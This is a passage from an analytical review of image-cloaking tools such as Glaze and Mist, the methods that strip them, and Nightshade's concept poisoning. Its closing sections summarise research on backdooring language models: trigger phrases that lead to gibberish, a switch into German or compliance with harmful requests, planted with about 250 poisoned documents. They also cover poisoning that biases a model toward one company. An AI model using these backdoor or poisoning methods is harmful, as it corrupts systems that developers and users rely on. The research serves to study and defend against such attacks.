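Attacks on the denoiser may work mostly through the encoder. Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation*, found that cloaks from AdvDM, PhotoGuard and Mist changed the latent by up to ten times as much as the pixels, after scaling the two to be comparable. When they skipped the encoder and altered the latent directly, the denoiser still predicted the noise reasonably well, even with a limit nearly ten times as large as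 the usual one for pixels. They also found that cloaks that *reduce* the denoiser's error protect pictures too, by making the output blurry. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that cloaks protect pictures by raising the error.

This is consistent with Shan and colleagues' finding that a generator's encoder is harder to fool than a face recogniser's, because the generator's encoder can still be much easier to fool than its denoiser. Xue and colleagues tested image editing and textual inversion, where the denoiser stays fixed, so their result is weaker evidence about Anti-DreamBooth, which is built for a denoiser that changes. For the other tools, it suggests that most of the protection comes from fooling the encoder, and that restoring the original latents would undo most of it.

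### How artists rated Glaze

Shan and colleagues did much better human testing than the other two teams. They surveyed 1,156 artists, then sent harder cases to 151 who had volunteered for more. The rated tests covered the styles of four current artists and nine historical ones. For each attempt at mimicry, a participant saw four generated pictures next to four originals and rated Glaze's protection on a five-point scale. The success rate is the share of participants who chose "successful" or "very successful".

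| Test, with a budget of 0.05 | Rated successful |
|---|---|
| No cloak | 4.2% to 4.6% |
| All training pictures cloaked | 93.3% to 94.3% |
| Artist and imitator use different encoders | over 90.2% |
| Scenario.gg, a commercial mimicry service | over 92.1% |
| Only a quarter of the pictures cloaked | 87.2% |
| Imitator adds noise or JPEG compression | over 87.4% |
| The same, then denoising or upscaling | over 85.3% |
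| Imitator trains the encoder to resist cloaks | over 88.7% |

According to the paper, all of these use Stable Diffusion 2.1 as their base model except Scenario.gg, which didn't disclose its model. Raising the budget to 0.2 barely helped, giving a success rate of 96.1%.

The quarter-cloaked result matters most for artists who already have years of uncloaked work online. More than 40% of those artists said they add over a quarter of their existing total each year. If they started cloaking everything now, a fifth or more of their online work would be cloaked in a year, compared with a quarter in the test. Still, 87.2% is surprisingly high, given that Fawkes lost most of its protection with a far smaller share of uncloaked photos and Anti-DreamBooth did almost nothing with one cloaked photo in four. Part of the gap could come from a real advantage of pushing every picture towards the same style,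 and part from the way artists scored success.

Shan and colleagues backed up the ratings with an automatic check. They used CLIP to rank 40 genres by how well they matched each generated picture, and counted the protection as successful if the artist's own genre was not in the top three. Across 199 artists, the protection succeeded for about 96% of pictures with cloaking and under 3% without.

They also considered an imitator who generates many pictures and keeps the best. In 4.3% of cases, at least one picture out of 100 passed the genre check, but artists mostly rated those pictures as failed imitations too.

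Spawning, an organisation that runs an opt-out scheme for AI training, was less impressed. Soon after the release, its *We tested Glaze art cloaking* described bypassing the tool in less than an hour. Spawning cloaked eight works by Salvador Dalí at the default settings, then fine-tuned one model on them and another on cleaned-up copies. Its staff thought even the first model's pictures looked like Dalí's. This is weak evidence, because the test covered only one very famous painter, the judges were the people who ran it, and Spawning was promoting a different approach. The Glaze team itself says on its website that the tool does little for styles that base models already know.

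### Why removing most of a cloak might not be enough

The robust training that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used on face recognisers had completely defeated Fawkes and LowKey, so it was the most important test for Glaze. Shan and colleagues had a theory for why Glaze would pass. A face recogniser outputs a name, so once robust training has removed enough of the cloak's effect for the recogniser to give the right name, the small shift that remains in its features doesn't matter. A generator's output varies continuously with its features, so any remaining shift shows up in the picture as a blend of the artist's style and the target's. An imitation is useful only if it is good, and a realistic portrait with traces of Van Gogh's brushwork is a poor imitation of a realist's style.

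The argument shows that leftover poison has some effect on a generator, but not that the effect is big enough to matter. Continuity also helps the imitator, because if a smaller shift always means a smaller change in the picture, each partial clean-up gets the imitator closer to the real style. With a classifier, by contrast, a defence that removes half the shift may gain nothing. How much of a cloak an imitator has to remove therefore has to be tested, and the answer depends on who is looking at the results.

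To test it, Shan and colleagues ran Glaze on a large number of paintings and trained the encoder to give each cloaked painting the same features as its original:

$$\min_{\mathcal{E}}\ \big\|\mathcal{E}(x_{\text{cloaked}})-\mathcal{E}(x_{\text{original}})\big\|_2^2$$

An encoder could satisfy this by returning zeros for every picture, so they also trained it to keep enough information for the decoder to redraw the image. This changed the features so much that they had to fine-tune the decoder and the generator to match. The robust training partly worked, since the imitations showed less and less of the target style as it went on. But the quality of the imitations also dropped sharply, and artists still rated the protection successful more than 88.7% of the time. The paper reports that training a separate encoder to remove the cloak while keeping the original features also failed.

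The imitator could instead try to find the cloaked pictures and throw them out. Shan and colleagues gave a detector 20 clean pictures by an artist and had it flag any new picture that looked unusual. It caught fewer than 53% of the cloaked pictures, and more than a third of the pictures it flagged were clean. But this detector had never seen a cloaked picture. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained their much better detector for face cloaks on cloaked examples, and an imitator could make such examples with Glaze. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector could do.

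In the first three months after the release, other people tried their own methods. One repeatedly smoothed the pixels to remove the cloak, and another worked out a prompt for a style from a single picture. Shan and colleagues tested both and report that neither worked, though they support this with sample pictures rather than ratings.

### What counted as success

The artists counted protection as successful whether an imitation had the wrong style or was just a bad picture, so their ratings don't separate the two. In the tests on DALL·E-mega, a weaker open generator, they rated protection successful about 30% of the time even when there was no cloak, apparently because the model's images were so poor.

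For an artist this is a reasonable way to score Glaze, because a customer won't accept a smeared portrait, whatever smeared it. But it makes the countermeasure results hard to interpret. If the imitator adds noise to the training pictures, the model learns to draw noisy pictures, artists call the imitation a failure, and that counts as a success for Glaze. The problem is clearer in the robust training test. With more training, Glaze's success rate first fell and then rose, even though the cloak was having less influence on the style, because the training was ruining the pictures.

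Someone defending a model needs a new approach if the cloak survives the cleaning, but only a better cleaning tool if the cleaning removes the cloak and damages the picture, and those tools keep improving. One could distinguish the two cases by cleaning uncloaked pictures the same way and comparing the results, but the success rates for these tests cover only cloaked art.

The genre check would have helped here because it mostly ignores quality. It counted only about 6% of DALL·E-mega's poor uncloaked pictures as protected, while the artists counted 30%. That the check mostly ignores quality is also the best reason to believe the main result, because bad drawing alone can't explain a jump from 3% to 96%. Glaze did change the style that the model learned, at least with the paper's training setup. But Shan and colleagues relied on the artists' ratings to judge the countermeasures, because the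 genre check ignores quality.

The training setup was also a problem. Hönig and colleagues asked for the fine-tuning script and received one that used Stable Diffusion 1.5, not the 2.1 that the Glaze paper reports. This script made noticeably worse imitations even from uncloaked art. They also point out that the paper's figure of 32 pictures per training step doesn't fit with training sets of at most 34, so the figure of about 4,000 passes over each painting may be wrong. Glaze protected art much less well against a standard public script that wasn't designed to get around cloaking.

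Even a test done in good faith can miss effective attacks. The team that builds a cloak usually tests it first, and has to choose a training script and a list of countermeasures. But an imitator can use anything, including combinations the designers didn't think of. Shan and colleagues made sensible choices: compression followed by upscaling, and noise followed by denoising. They measured success rates of 85% and above for Glaze against these countermeasures, but didn't establish how it would do against the best attack an imitator could make.

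### The authors' own warning

Shan and colleagues acknowledged this in their paper, writing that a future countermeasure might overcome any technique they use today and expose art that artists had already cloaked, and that they are "under no illusion" that Glaze will last. They repeated the warning on the download page and in emails to artists, and still call Glaze "not a permanent solution against AI mimicry" on their website. Gautam Kamath, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo who was not involved, told Scientific American the same thing about cloaking tools in general.

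The Glaze paper also acknowledges that the tool can't do much for established artists whose older work other people already have, because an imitator can train on that work and ignore everything newer. It counters that styles change. In its survey, 81% of artists said their style had changed, and half of those worried less about someone copying the old one.

The team keeps the program's code secret to make attacks harder to design. This probably slows some imitators, but robust training only requires running the program.

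They argue that it was still worth releasing because artists were losing work in 2023, while lawsuits and regulation would take years. In a later note on the Glaze website, they compare Glaze to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them. The comparison is fair about the value of temporary protection, but unlike a virus scanner's update, a new version of Glaze can't help with pictures that imitators have already saved.

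## 2023 to 2024: image clean-up and ordinary fine-tuning defeat style cloaks

VentureBeat reported that people had downloaded Glaze more than 2.3 million times by March 2024. IMPRESS, a method for removing Glaze's cloaks, had already come out in October 2023, seven months after Glaze. It was the first countermeasure designed specifically against style cloaks.

### IMPRESS and the reply to it

If you encode an ordinary picture and then decode the result, you get nearly the same picture back. A Glaze cloak gives the picture the latent of a restyled version, so the decoder returns something closer to that version. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *IMPRESS*, show this with a Monet that looks untouched after cloaking but comes back visibly changed, with a hint of Cubism. An imitator can measure this mismatch without having the original, and can then adjust the picture to reduce it:

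$$\min_{x'}\ \big\|x'-\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x'))\big\|_2^2\;+\;\alpha\cdot\max\big(\text{LPIPS}(x',\,x_c)-p,\;0\big)$$

Here $x_c$ is the cloaked picture, $x'$ the cleaned one, $\mathcal{E}$ the encoder and $\mathcal{D}$ the decoder. The first term measures how much the picture changes when it passes through the encoder and decoder. The second is Glaze's penalty for visible change, measured here from the cloaked picture. The cloaked picture looks almost like the original, so the cleaned one should too.

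Cao and colleagues wrote their own version of Glaze from its paper and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 24 works per artist. They then tested the generated pictures with the Glaze paper's CLIP genre check. The artist's genre was in the top three for 90.8% of pictures after training on uncloaked art, 42.5% after training on cloaked art, and 87.0% after training on cloaked art that had been cleaned. A second classifier gave 95.4%, 42.9% and 82.3%. On the second classifier, JPEG compression or resizing raised the figure from 42.9% to about 68%, and adding noise didn't help.

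Cao and colleagues also tried to build a cloak that would survive IMPRESS, by adding the mismatch between a picture and its decoded version to the quantities that Glaze minimizes. With a low weight on the new term, the cloak still worked, but IMPRESS still removed it. With a very high weight, the cloak gave little protection, and the genre check succeeded 77.1% of the time even without cleaning. Cao and colleagues suspect that protecting a style conflicts with surviving clean-up. That seems right, since the cloak works by making the encoder encode the picture wrongly, and a wrongly encoded picture usually decodes to something else.

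The Glaze team got the code from Cao and colleagues and tested it. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) object that the original tests used painters such as Monet and Van Gogh, whose styles the base model had already learned. Imitations of two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim Van Deun, still had obvious flaws after cleaning, as did imitations of smooth, realistic paintings by Ivan Shishkin and Ivan Aivazovsky. Cleaning also blurred uncloaked pictures.

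The Glaze team also rejects the genre check from its own Glaze paper, because the check doesn't detect damage that cleaning does to quality. The team says it dropped the check with Glaze 1.1, in October 2023. It would prefer human judges, but doubts that ordinary paid raters know enough about art.

The reply's evidence is a few sample pictures by four artists, with no ratings. Its point about famous painters is still good. A model already trained on Monet's work may need little fine-tuning to imitate him, so it might get the genre right even if the cloak is only half removed. But the cloak had more than halved the genre score for painters of this kind, so their fame can't fully explain why the score recovered. The point about quality matters more to an imitator, who needs pictures good enough to sell, than to a company that wants to stop its model from learning something false. If the company's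 model learns the right style but draws it a bit blurrily, the cleaning has removed most of the poison's effect.

### INSIGHT

*Rethinking the Invisible Protection against Unauthorized Image Usage in Stable Diffusion* (An, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports that IMPRESS tended to make Mist's cloaks worse by strengthening the "MIST" pattern they add to a picture. Strengthening the pattern is one way to make a cloaked picture match its reconstruction, so a picture can match its own reconstruction without resembling the original.

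Their own program, INSIGHT, adds a photograph of the cloaked picture as a reference. A camera records roughly what a person would see and loses some of the finely tuned pixel changes. INSIGHT then adjusts the cloaked picture so that the encoder and the denoiser both process it more like the photograph and less like the original cloaked version. Training on the photographs alone also helped, but traces of the Mist pattern sometimes remained.

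An and colleagues tested nine style cloaks on the work of seven painters. On average, the genre check succeeded about 90% of the time without cloaks, 35% with them, 59% after cropping and enlarging the pictures, and roughly 83% after INSIGHT. Human raters strongly preferred INSIGHT's results to those of IMPRESS and of cropping. These ratings rank the countermeasures but don't measure how close INSIGHT's results come to those from uncloaked art.

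### A comparison with uncloaked art

Hönig and colleagues measured exactly that in the study they released in June 2024. They tested Glaze 1.1.1, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth on ten artists, five historical and five living, with 18 pictures each. They checked that the base model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, couldn't imitate the living artists from their names alone. After cloaking all the pictures, they fine-tuned the model on them directly, as a baseline, and again after each of four countermeasures:

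- **Noise:** the imitator adds random noise to the pictures.
- **DiffPure:** the imitator adds noise, then has a second image generator remove it.
- **Noisy upscaling:** the imitator adds noise, then uses an upscaler, a generative model that redraws a picture at a higher resolution.
- **IMPRESS++:** the imitator uses a modified IMPRESS, steers the fine-tuned model away from the cloaked style, and cleans up its output.

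The first three change only the training pictures, so they also work with a commercial fine-tuning service that keeps its model private. IMPRESS++ needs access to the model.

Each fine-tuned model drew ten prompts, such as "a feathered car". For each one, five raters compared the result with a picture from a model trained on the same artist's uncloaked work. They said which picture had the higher quality and, separately, which one fitted the artist's style better. For one artist and one question, the success rate is

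$$\text{success rate}=\frac{1}{10\cdot 5}\ \sum_{\text{prompts}}\ \sum_{\text{raters}}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{rater prefers the imitation trained on cloaked art}\big]$$

The last term is 1 if the rater prefers that imitation and 0 otherwise. Raters who can't tell the two apart choose each about half the time, so 50% means the cloak gave no protection. A perfect cloak would give a rate near 0%.

For example, when Hönig and colleagues used noisy upscaling against Glaze on the work of a living artist they call A4, the resulting imitations won 27 of the 50 quality votes, or 54%. With so few votes, chance typically moves the figure by about 7 points, so 54% is not meaningfully different from 50%.

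These are the averages over all ten artists, with quality first and style second:

| What the imitator does | Glaze | Mist | Anti-DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 22.2% / 30.8% | 9.0% / 19.4% | 11.6% / 21.8% |
| Noise | 29.6% / 35.4% | 21.0% / 35.4% | 20.6% / 31.2% |
| IMPRESS++ | 35.4% / 27.8% | 37.4% / 31.6% | 32.2% / 28.6% |
| DiffPure | 32.0% / 37.6% | 35.8% / 37.4% | 26.6% / 31.0% |
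| Noisy upscaling | 39.4% / 41.6% | 42.8% / 44.2% | 45.0% / 44.0% |

Noisy upscaling worked best against all three tools. Its success rate for the median artist, averaged over quality and style, was above 40% against each one. IMPRESS++, the most complicated method, had no clear advantage, and against Glaze it gave a slightly worse style match than doing nothing.

### Why noise works where compression failed

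In 2023, the Glaze team tested compression followed by upscaling, and artists still rated the protection successful more than 85% of the time. Hönig and colleagues kept the upscaling but replaced the compression with noise.

An upscaler on its own mostly preserves a cloak, because it is designed to keep whatever is in the picture. Compressing the picture first doesn't solve this, and it leaves marks that the upscaler magnifies. The upscaler can remove added random noise, however, because it was trained on noisy pictures.

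Adding noise alone isn't enough to defeat a cloak either. The random changes mostly cancel out while the cloak's changes add up, so the cloak still has an effect.

What the noise does is hide the cloak from the upscaler, which then has to guess what was underneath from what pictures usually look like. A much simplified version of that guess, which assumes that everything follows a normal distribution, is

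$$\hat a=\frac{s^2}{s^2+n^2}\;y$$

Here $y$ is a pattern's strength in the noisy picture, $s$ is its typical strength in ordinary pictures, and $n$ is its typical strength in the noise. The result $\hat a$ is the best estimate of the pattern's strength before the noise was added. If $n$ is 10, a broad brushstroke with $s=50$ keeps 2500/2600, or 96%, of its strength. A faint pattern with $s=1$, which ordinary pictures barely contain, keeps 1/101, or about 1%. Much of a cloak is made of such faint patterns. Without noise, $n$ is 0 and every pattern keeps its full strength, including those in the cloak.

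The same formula suggests a drawback, since fine canvas texture can be as faint as a cloak. When it is, the upscaler removes both and draws plausible texture in their place. The Glaze team's main objection, in its update note, was that the method discards the artist's own pixels along with the cloak. The note adds that faces, textured art and high-contrast art are affected most.

Hönig and colleagues had checked whether noisy upscaling itself damages images by running it on uncloaked originals by six artists. Raters preferred the processed version 50% of the time for quality and 48.3% for style. Each question got only 60 votes, so the test can't rule out damage to particular styles, but on average the clean-up did little visible harm. The gap between Glaze's 40% and an even 50% is therefore probably due mostly to leftover cloak, although a model could also be missing detail that the raters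 didn't notice.

The clean-up took 217 seconds per picture on a workstation graphics card, or about an hour for an artist's 18 pictures.

### Glaze against an ordinary fine-tuning script

Glaze did poorly even when the imitator did nothing to get around it. Hönig and colleagues summarise the result by saying that raters preferred the imitation made from cloaked art to the one made from uncloaked art 30% of the time. That is close to the figure for style, but the figure for quality was 22.2%. They calculate that the original Glaze study implies a rate of at most 10%, because a rater would prefer the cloaked imitation only if it succeeded, which happened about 6% of the time in that study, or if the uncloaked one failed, which happened about 4% of the time.

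They attribute the difference mainly to the fine-tuning script. They used a standard public script for Stable Diffusion 2.1, while the Glaze team used version 1.5 with a different software library and other training settings. The two versions share an encoder, so a cloaked picture has the same misleading latent in both, and the difference must come from what the denoiser learns from that latent. Nobody has isolated which setting matters, but a script that is better at learning a style is presumably also better at learning whatever traces of it remain after cloaking.

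The direct comparison of the two scripts consists of sample pictures for one living artist, Stas Voloshin. The two studies also used different raters and asked them different questions, so the script may not account for the whole gap between 10% and 30%. Still, failing when the fine-tuning script changes is a more basic weakness than failing against a clean-up method, because an imitator can benefit without knowing that the pictures are cloaked.

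A hostile poisoner can't choose the victim's training settings either. But that offers little reassurance to a company that trains models, because the Glaze team's training script was also ordinary, and the poison worked well against it.

### How much the ratings can support

The study's results counter the objection that clean-up works only for famous painters. With noisy upscaling, the average success rate across all three tools was 42.2% for historical artists and 43.5% for living ones. For Glaze alone, the averages were 43% for historical artists and 38% for living ones, and most of that difference comes from one living artist, A1.

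Results varied a lot between artists. With noisy upscaling against Glaze, the quality score was 12% for A1 and 56% for Edward Hopper. Hönig and colleagues note that A1's style was hard to imitate even from uncloaked pictures. In cases where all five raters preferred the imitation made from uncloaked art, they often found that neither imitation matched the artist's style well, though the one made from cleaned art was clear and free of cloak marks. An artist cannot find out in advance how well a cloak will protect their style.

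The raters were paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, because most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached didn't want to take part in a study that might show the tools failing. Lay people may miss things that a professional would see. Hönig and colleagues reply that lay people also buy art, so an imitation that satisfies them can take work away from an artist.

Careless raters are a bigger worry, because random clicking pushes every score towards 50%, which here counts as success for the imitator. In a pilot study, the answers were barely better than chance. For the main study, Hönig and colleagues added a training session and kept only raters who got at least 80% of the control questions right. The quality score for Mist without countermeasures was 9.0%. Half of all random votes would have gone to the cloaked imitation, so at most 18% of the votes in that test were random, though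 raters probably guessed more often in tests where the pictures were harder to tell apart.

Hönig and colleagues tested a weaker version of Mist than they could have. They limited its changes to 8 per pixel value, which they describe as the limit its designers tested, although the formula in the Mist paper allows 17. They also used only the part of Mist that attacks the encoder, because they couldn't get the denoiser part to protect pictures reliably.

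Hönig and colleagues chose Stable Diffusion 2.1, already an old model by 2024, because it was the best open model when the cloaks came out and all three tools were supposed to work on it. If anything, this choice favours the artists, since a cloak computed for one encoder often works less well against another.

Hönig and colleagues write that imitations made with their best methods are, on average, indistinguishable from those made with uncloaked art. This is slightly too strong for noisy upscaling, which removed most of the protection but not quite all of it. Each average in the table comes from 500 votes, so chance should move it by only two or three points, and noisy upscaling's scores of 39% to 45% are further below 50% than that. The uncloaked imitations weren't perfect either. Raters in a separate survey called them at least somewhat successful in just over 70% of cases.

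### The best of four

The claim that the pictures are indistinguishable rests partly on another figure, which estimates how much an imitator gains by trying all four countermeasures and keeping the best picture. For each prompt, Hönig and colleagues took the method that the raters had liked most. The average success rate then rose above 50% for every tool, ranging from 51.2% to 62.0% depending on the tool and the question. Taken literally, this would mean that cloaked art makes better training data than uncloaked art.

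The survey covered 15 combinations of tool and method, and the paper describes no further vote on the winning pictures. The same votes seem to have both picked and scored the winners, which inflates the score because a picture wins partly by chance.

Suppose that each of the four methods really wins 40% of votes on every prompt, and that all votes are independent. Let $F(k)$ be the probability that one method gets at most $k$ of its five votes. For $k$ from 0 to 4, this is 0.078, 0.337, 0.683, 0.913 and 0.990. All four methods get at most $k$ votes with probability $F(k)^4$, so the winner's average number of votes is

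$$\sum_{k=0}^{4}\big(1-F(k)^4\big)\approx 3.12$$

That is 62% of the five votes. Four methods that each lose to uncloaked art would appear to beat it comfortably.

Hönig and colleagues probably picked the winners by combining the quality and style votes, since in a few cases the best-of-four score on one question is lower than a single method's score. With ten votes per picture, the same calculation gives 56%, which is within the 54% to 58% range of the paper's averages over both questions.

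Luck could therefore explain most of the apparent advantage over uncloaked art. Some of the gain is probably real, for two reasons. Three of the four methods score well below 40%, so the lucky winner's expected score is lower than 56%. An imitator can also look at four pictures and choose one. Measuring the real gain would require showing the chosen pictures to new raters and giving the uncloaked model four attempts as well.

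### Updates and the pictures already online

New versions of Glaze and Mist came out after the survey ended. Hönig and colleagues tried both on Voloshin's cartoon-like pictures, the kind of smooth art that Glaze 2.0 was supposed to protect better. The new cloaks were more visible, and noisy upscaling still allowed nearly perfect imitations. Hönig and colleagues tested only one artist and collected no ratings, but the Glaze team confirmed in its own tests that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on 2.0.

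Hönig and colleagues had shared their results with the tools' designers before publishing, and the Glaze team responded with version 2.1, which it described as a short-term fix. The team first tested 2.1 against its own copy of noisy upscaling, then added results from Hönig and colleagues' code, which produced better pictures than the copy did. Again using sample pictures as evidence, the team says that 2.1 protects better than earlier versions but that results vary a lot between artists. Protection is weakest for smooth art with clear colours and for styles that base models can already imitate, such as anime.

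The Glaze Project's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI* page now offers version 2.2, which it advertises for its support of newer graphics cards. The Glaze website lists two known attacks, IMPRESS and noisy upscaling, but not INSIGHT or *LightShed*, a later attack that learns to recognise cloaks from the tools' own output.

Cloak designers can plan for a particular clean-up method. *StyleGuard* (2025) describes a cloak computed against an upscaler as well as an image generator. In its sample pictures, imitations of Van Gogh came out distorted even after noisy upscaling with a different upscaler. But an imitator who sees the distortion can switch to another clean-up method. *COPYRIGHTMETER* (2024) tested 17 protection methods for image generators against a range of attacks and found that 16 were not resilient.

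The Glaze team expects artists to re-treat their old pictures with new versions of Glaze as attacks appear. Hönig and colleagues argue that artists who trust a tool too much may post work they would otherwise have kept offline. The Glaze team reads this as the broader claim that imperfect protection is worse than none. How often artists post work because of misplaced trust depends on whether they take in the Glaze team's warnings, and neither group has measured how often it happens.

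A new cloak does not protect the old copies that imitators and web archives already have. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues described this second-mover advantage for faces. About 20 pictures are enough to learn a style, so no later version of Glaze can protect an artist who posted that many cloaked with version 1.1, unless their style changes.

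## 2023 to 2026: how few samples it takes to poison a large model

Glaze is meant to stop an imitator from learning one artist's style, while Nightshade, from the same University of Chicago group, is meant to damage the base model for everyone who uses it. People can run pictures of dogs through Nightshade and post them online. If a company trains its model on enough of them, the model starts drawing cats when users ask for dogs. Shan and colleagues hope this risk will push companies to respect opt-out requests and pay for licences. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days.

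Most people thought such large models were safe from poisoning. Earlier backdoor attacks on classifiers had needed about 5% of the training set, and attacks meant to cause general damage had needed 20%. For a base model trained on 600 million pictures, even 1% would be 6 million.

### Concept sparsity

A poisoner who wants to corrupt only the word "dog" has to outweigh only the part of the dataset that teaches the model about dogs. Shan and colleagues measured how big such parts are in LAION-Aesthetic, a public set of 600 million captioned images, treating every noun in the captions as a concept. They found that over 92% of the concepts each appear in under 0.04% of the captions, or fewer than 240,000 images, and called this concept sparsity. "Dragon" appears in 0.049% of the captions and "alien" in 0.0087%.

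Counting exact words understates how much clean data a concept has, since a model also learns about dogs from pictures captioned "puppy". When Shan and colleagues included closely related words, the share of images for "portrait" rose from 0.17% to 3.28%, while the share for "fantasy" barely changed. Over 92% of concepts were still each linked to less than 0.2% of the images, or 1.2 million.

The first attack used a crude poison, pictures of cats with captions about dogs. After three pretrained models, including Stable Diffusion XL, were updated on data containing 750 of these pairs, they drew the wrong thing about 85% of the time. With 1,000 pairs, they did so over 90% of the time. Poisoning a small model trained from scratch took 500 to 1,000 pairs. A person can catch these pairs, and so can software that compares captions with pictures. Cloaking the pictures with Glaze's method hides the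 mismatch, but that attack took about 800 images, hardly fewer than the crude one.

### How Nightshade makes its poison

Ordinary pictures of dogs differ in breed, pose, lighting and caption, so the changes they make to a model during training partly cancel out. Shan and colleagues reasoned that poison images would count for more if they all pushed the same way. To turn "dog" into "cat", the program works as follows:

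1. It takes a large collection of captioned dog pictures, finds the 5,000 captions whose text features are closest to the word "dog", and picks some of them at random. The random choice makes it harder for a model trainer to work out which pictures it used.
2. It asks an image generator for "a photo of a cat", once for each caption. These are the anchor images. Generated cats are close to the model's own idea of a typical cat, so they agree with one another better than photographs would.
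3. It takes the real dog picture that belongs to each caption and changes it slightly, so that its features resemble those of one anchor image.

The third step uses the Glaze formula, with the anchor image as the target instead of a restyled version of the same picture. Nightshade is usually meant to change objects, which Glaze is designed to leave alone. The perturbation budget is 0.07, a little above the 0.05 used in most of the Glaze tests, and processing one picture takes about 94 seconds on a graphics card.

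The result is a clean-label poison. Before LightShed came out, the filters that Shan and colleagues tried missed more than half of these images.

### What a hundred images can do

Shan and colleagues trained each pretrained model further on 100,000 new images plus the poison images, then used it to generate 1,000 pictures of the poisoned concept. CLIP classified 70% to 80% of these pictures as the wrong concept when the models were trained with 50 Nightshade images, and more than 84% with 200, compared with under 8% for unpoisoned models. The researchers estimated that a successful attack needs about 100 poison images. Even with 25, people judged only 40% of the pictures that showed the right concept to be usable.

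The poisoner doesn't need to know which model the company uses. Shan and colleagues used one model to make 200 poison images, then trained a different model on them, and the attack still worked 72% to 90% of the time.

Rewording the prompt doesn't help much either, because the damage spreads to related words. With 100 poison images for one concept, the model got that concept wrong 85% of the time, the most closely related concepts 76%, and slightly more distant ones 69%. It got unrelated concepts wrong 5% of the time, no more often than a clean model did. Poisoning "fantasy art" also spoiled pictures in the style of Michael Whelan, a fantasy painter, even when the prompt didn't mention fantasy.

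When Nightshade poisoned 250 concepts at once, with 100 images each, the model got worse at drawing everything. Its score on FID, a measure of how far generated pictures are from real ones, rose from 15.0 to 39.6. Random noise scores 49.4. But the attack used 25,000 poison images, a fifth of all the images in the update (or a third, if the update had only 50,000 clean images, the figure in the paper's appendix). Earlier attacks needed about the same share to do general damage. Nightshade needs few samples to poison one concept, but this experiment gives no reason to think a few can ruin a whole model.

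The poison also survived further training. Shan and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 images, then trained it on 200,000 clean ones, and the attack still worked 84% of the time. But "dog", for example, appears in only about 0.1% of captions, so 200,000 random images would include roughly 200 captioned "dog". A company that knew which concept was poisoned could retrain on many more clean images of it.

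### Two per cent of what?

On the small model trained from scratch, Shan and colleagues varied the amount of clean data related to a concept and counted the poison images needed to reach 90% success. The number rose in proportion to the clean data and averaged about 2% of it.

The 2% applies to all clean images related to a concept, not only those whose captions contain the exact word. For a concept named in 240,000 LAION-Aesthetic captions, the related images make up 0.2% of the dataset, or 1.2 million images. The poisoner therefore needs 24,000 poison images, rather than the 4,800 implied by the caption count. "Alien" would need about 1,400, and "portrait" nearly 400,000.

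These figures are extrapolated from a model trained on a million images, with an average of 2,260 related images per concept. The rule is rough even for that model, since 2% of 2,260 is 45, but 50 poison images had a success rate of only 70% to 80%.

The rule also seems to clash with the main result. The pretrained models had already seen an average of 986,000 clean images per concept, so the poisoner should have needed nearly 20,000 images, not 100. This is probably because the earlier training was over, so the poison competed directly only with the clean images in the update. A set of 100,000 random images contains only about 100 captioned "dog", so the 100 poison images were about half of the new data on dogs. If so, models trained from scratch, or updated with plenty of old images mixed in, are much harder to poison than the 100-image result suggests. Shan and colleagues didn't test that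 at full scale.

### A near-constant number

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues reported a different answer for language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They tested whether a poisoner needs a fixed share of the training text or a fixed number of documents. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter, a standard recipe, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text. They also tried half and double the usual amount of text for the two smaller models, and trained each configuration three times, for 72 models in all.

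A poisoned document starts with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The model is supposed to learn to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. To test this, Souly and colleagues measured how much the trigger increased the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the model's output. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

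The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but it didn't work with 100. For the smallest model, 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text, and for the largest, they were 0.00016%.

The researchers found the same pattern with a backdoor that switches the model from English to German. They added it to a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mostly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned a finished chat model to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to that attack's success.

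Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy, and Souly and colleagues checked for it straight after pretraining. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The German backdoor slowly weakened when they kept training on clean text, and co-author Vasilios Mavroudis told Fortune (2025) that there was preliminary evidence of clean data having this effect.

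### Why both results can hold

Nightshade has to contradict what the clean data teaches. Every ordinary picture of a dog pulls the model back towards drawing dogs, and a bigger dataset has more of them. The trigger phrase, on the other hand, hardly ever appears in clean text, so nothing there teaches the model how to continue after it. A rough formula covers both cases:

$$p\ \approx\ p_0+\frac{c}{w}$$

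Here $p$ is the number of poisoned examples needed, $p_0$ is the number needed to teach the false pattern when no clean examples contradict it, $c$ is the number of clean examples that contradict it, and $w$ is the number of clean examples one poisoned example can outweigh. For the gibberish backdoor, $c$ is about zero, so $p$ stays at $p_0$, between 100 and 250, however much clean text there is. For Nightshade, $c$ is large and $w$ is about 50 by the 2% rule, so doubling the related clean data nearly doubles the poison needed.

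Training is more complicated than this formula. Souly and colleagues, for instance, needed more poisoned samples when they packed many of them into the same training step. But the formula fits a result that Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). Their poison has no trigger and is meant to make a language model favour one of two rivals, such as Boeing and Airbus, which ordinary text also discusses. They kept the poisoned share fixed while training larger models on more text, so the number of poisoned examples grew too, but the effect before fine-tuning stayed about the same. If only the number of poisoned examples mattered, we would expect the effect to grow.

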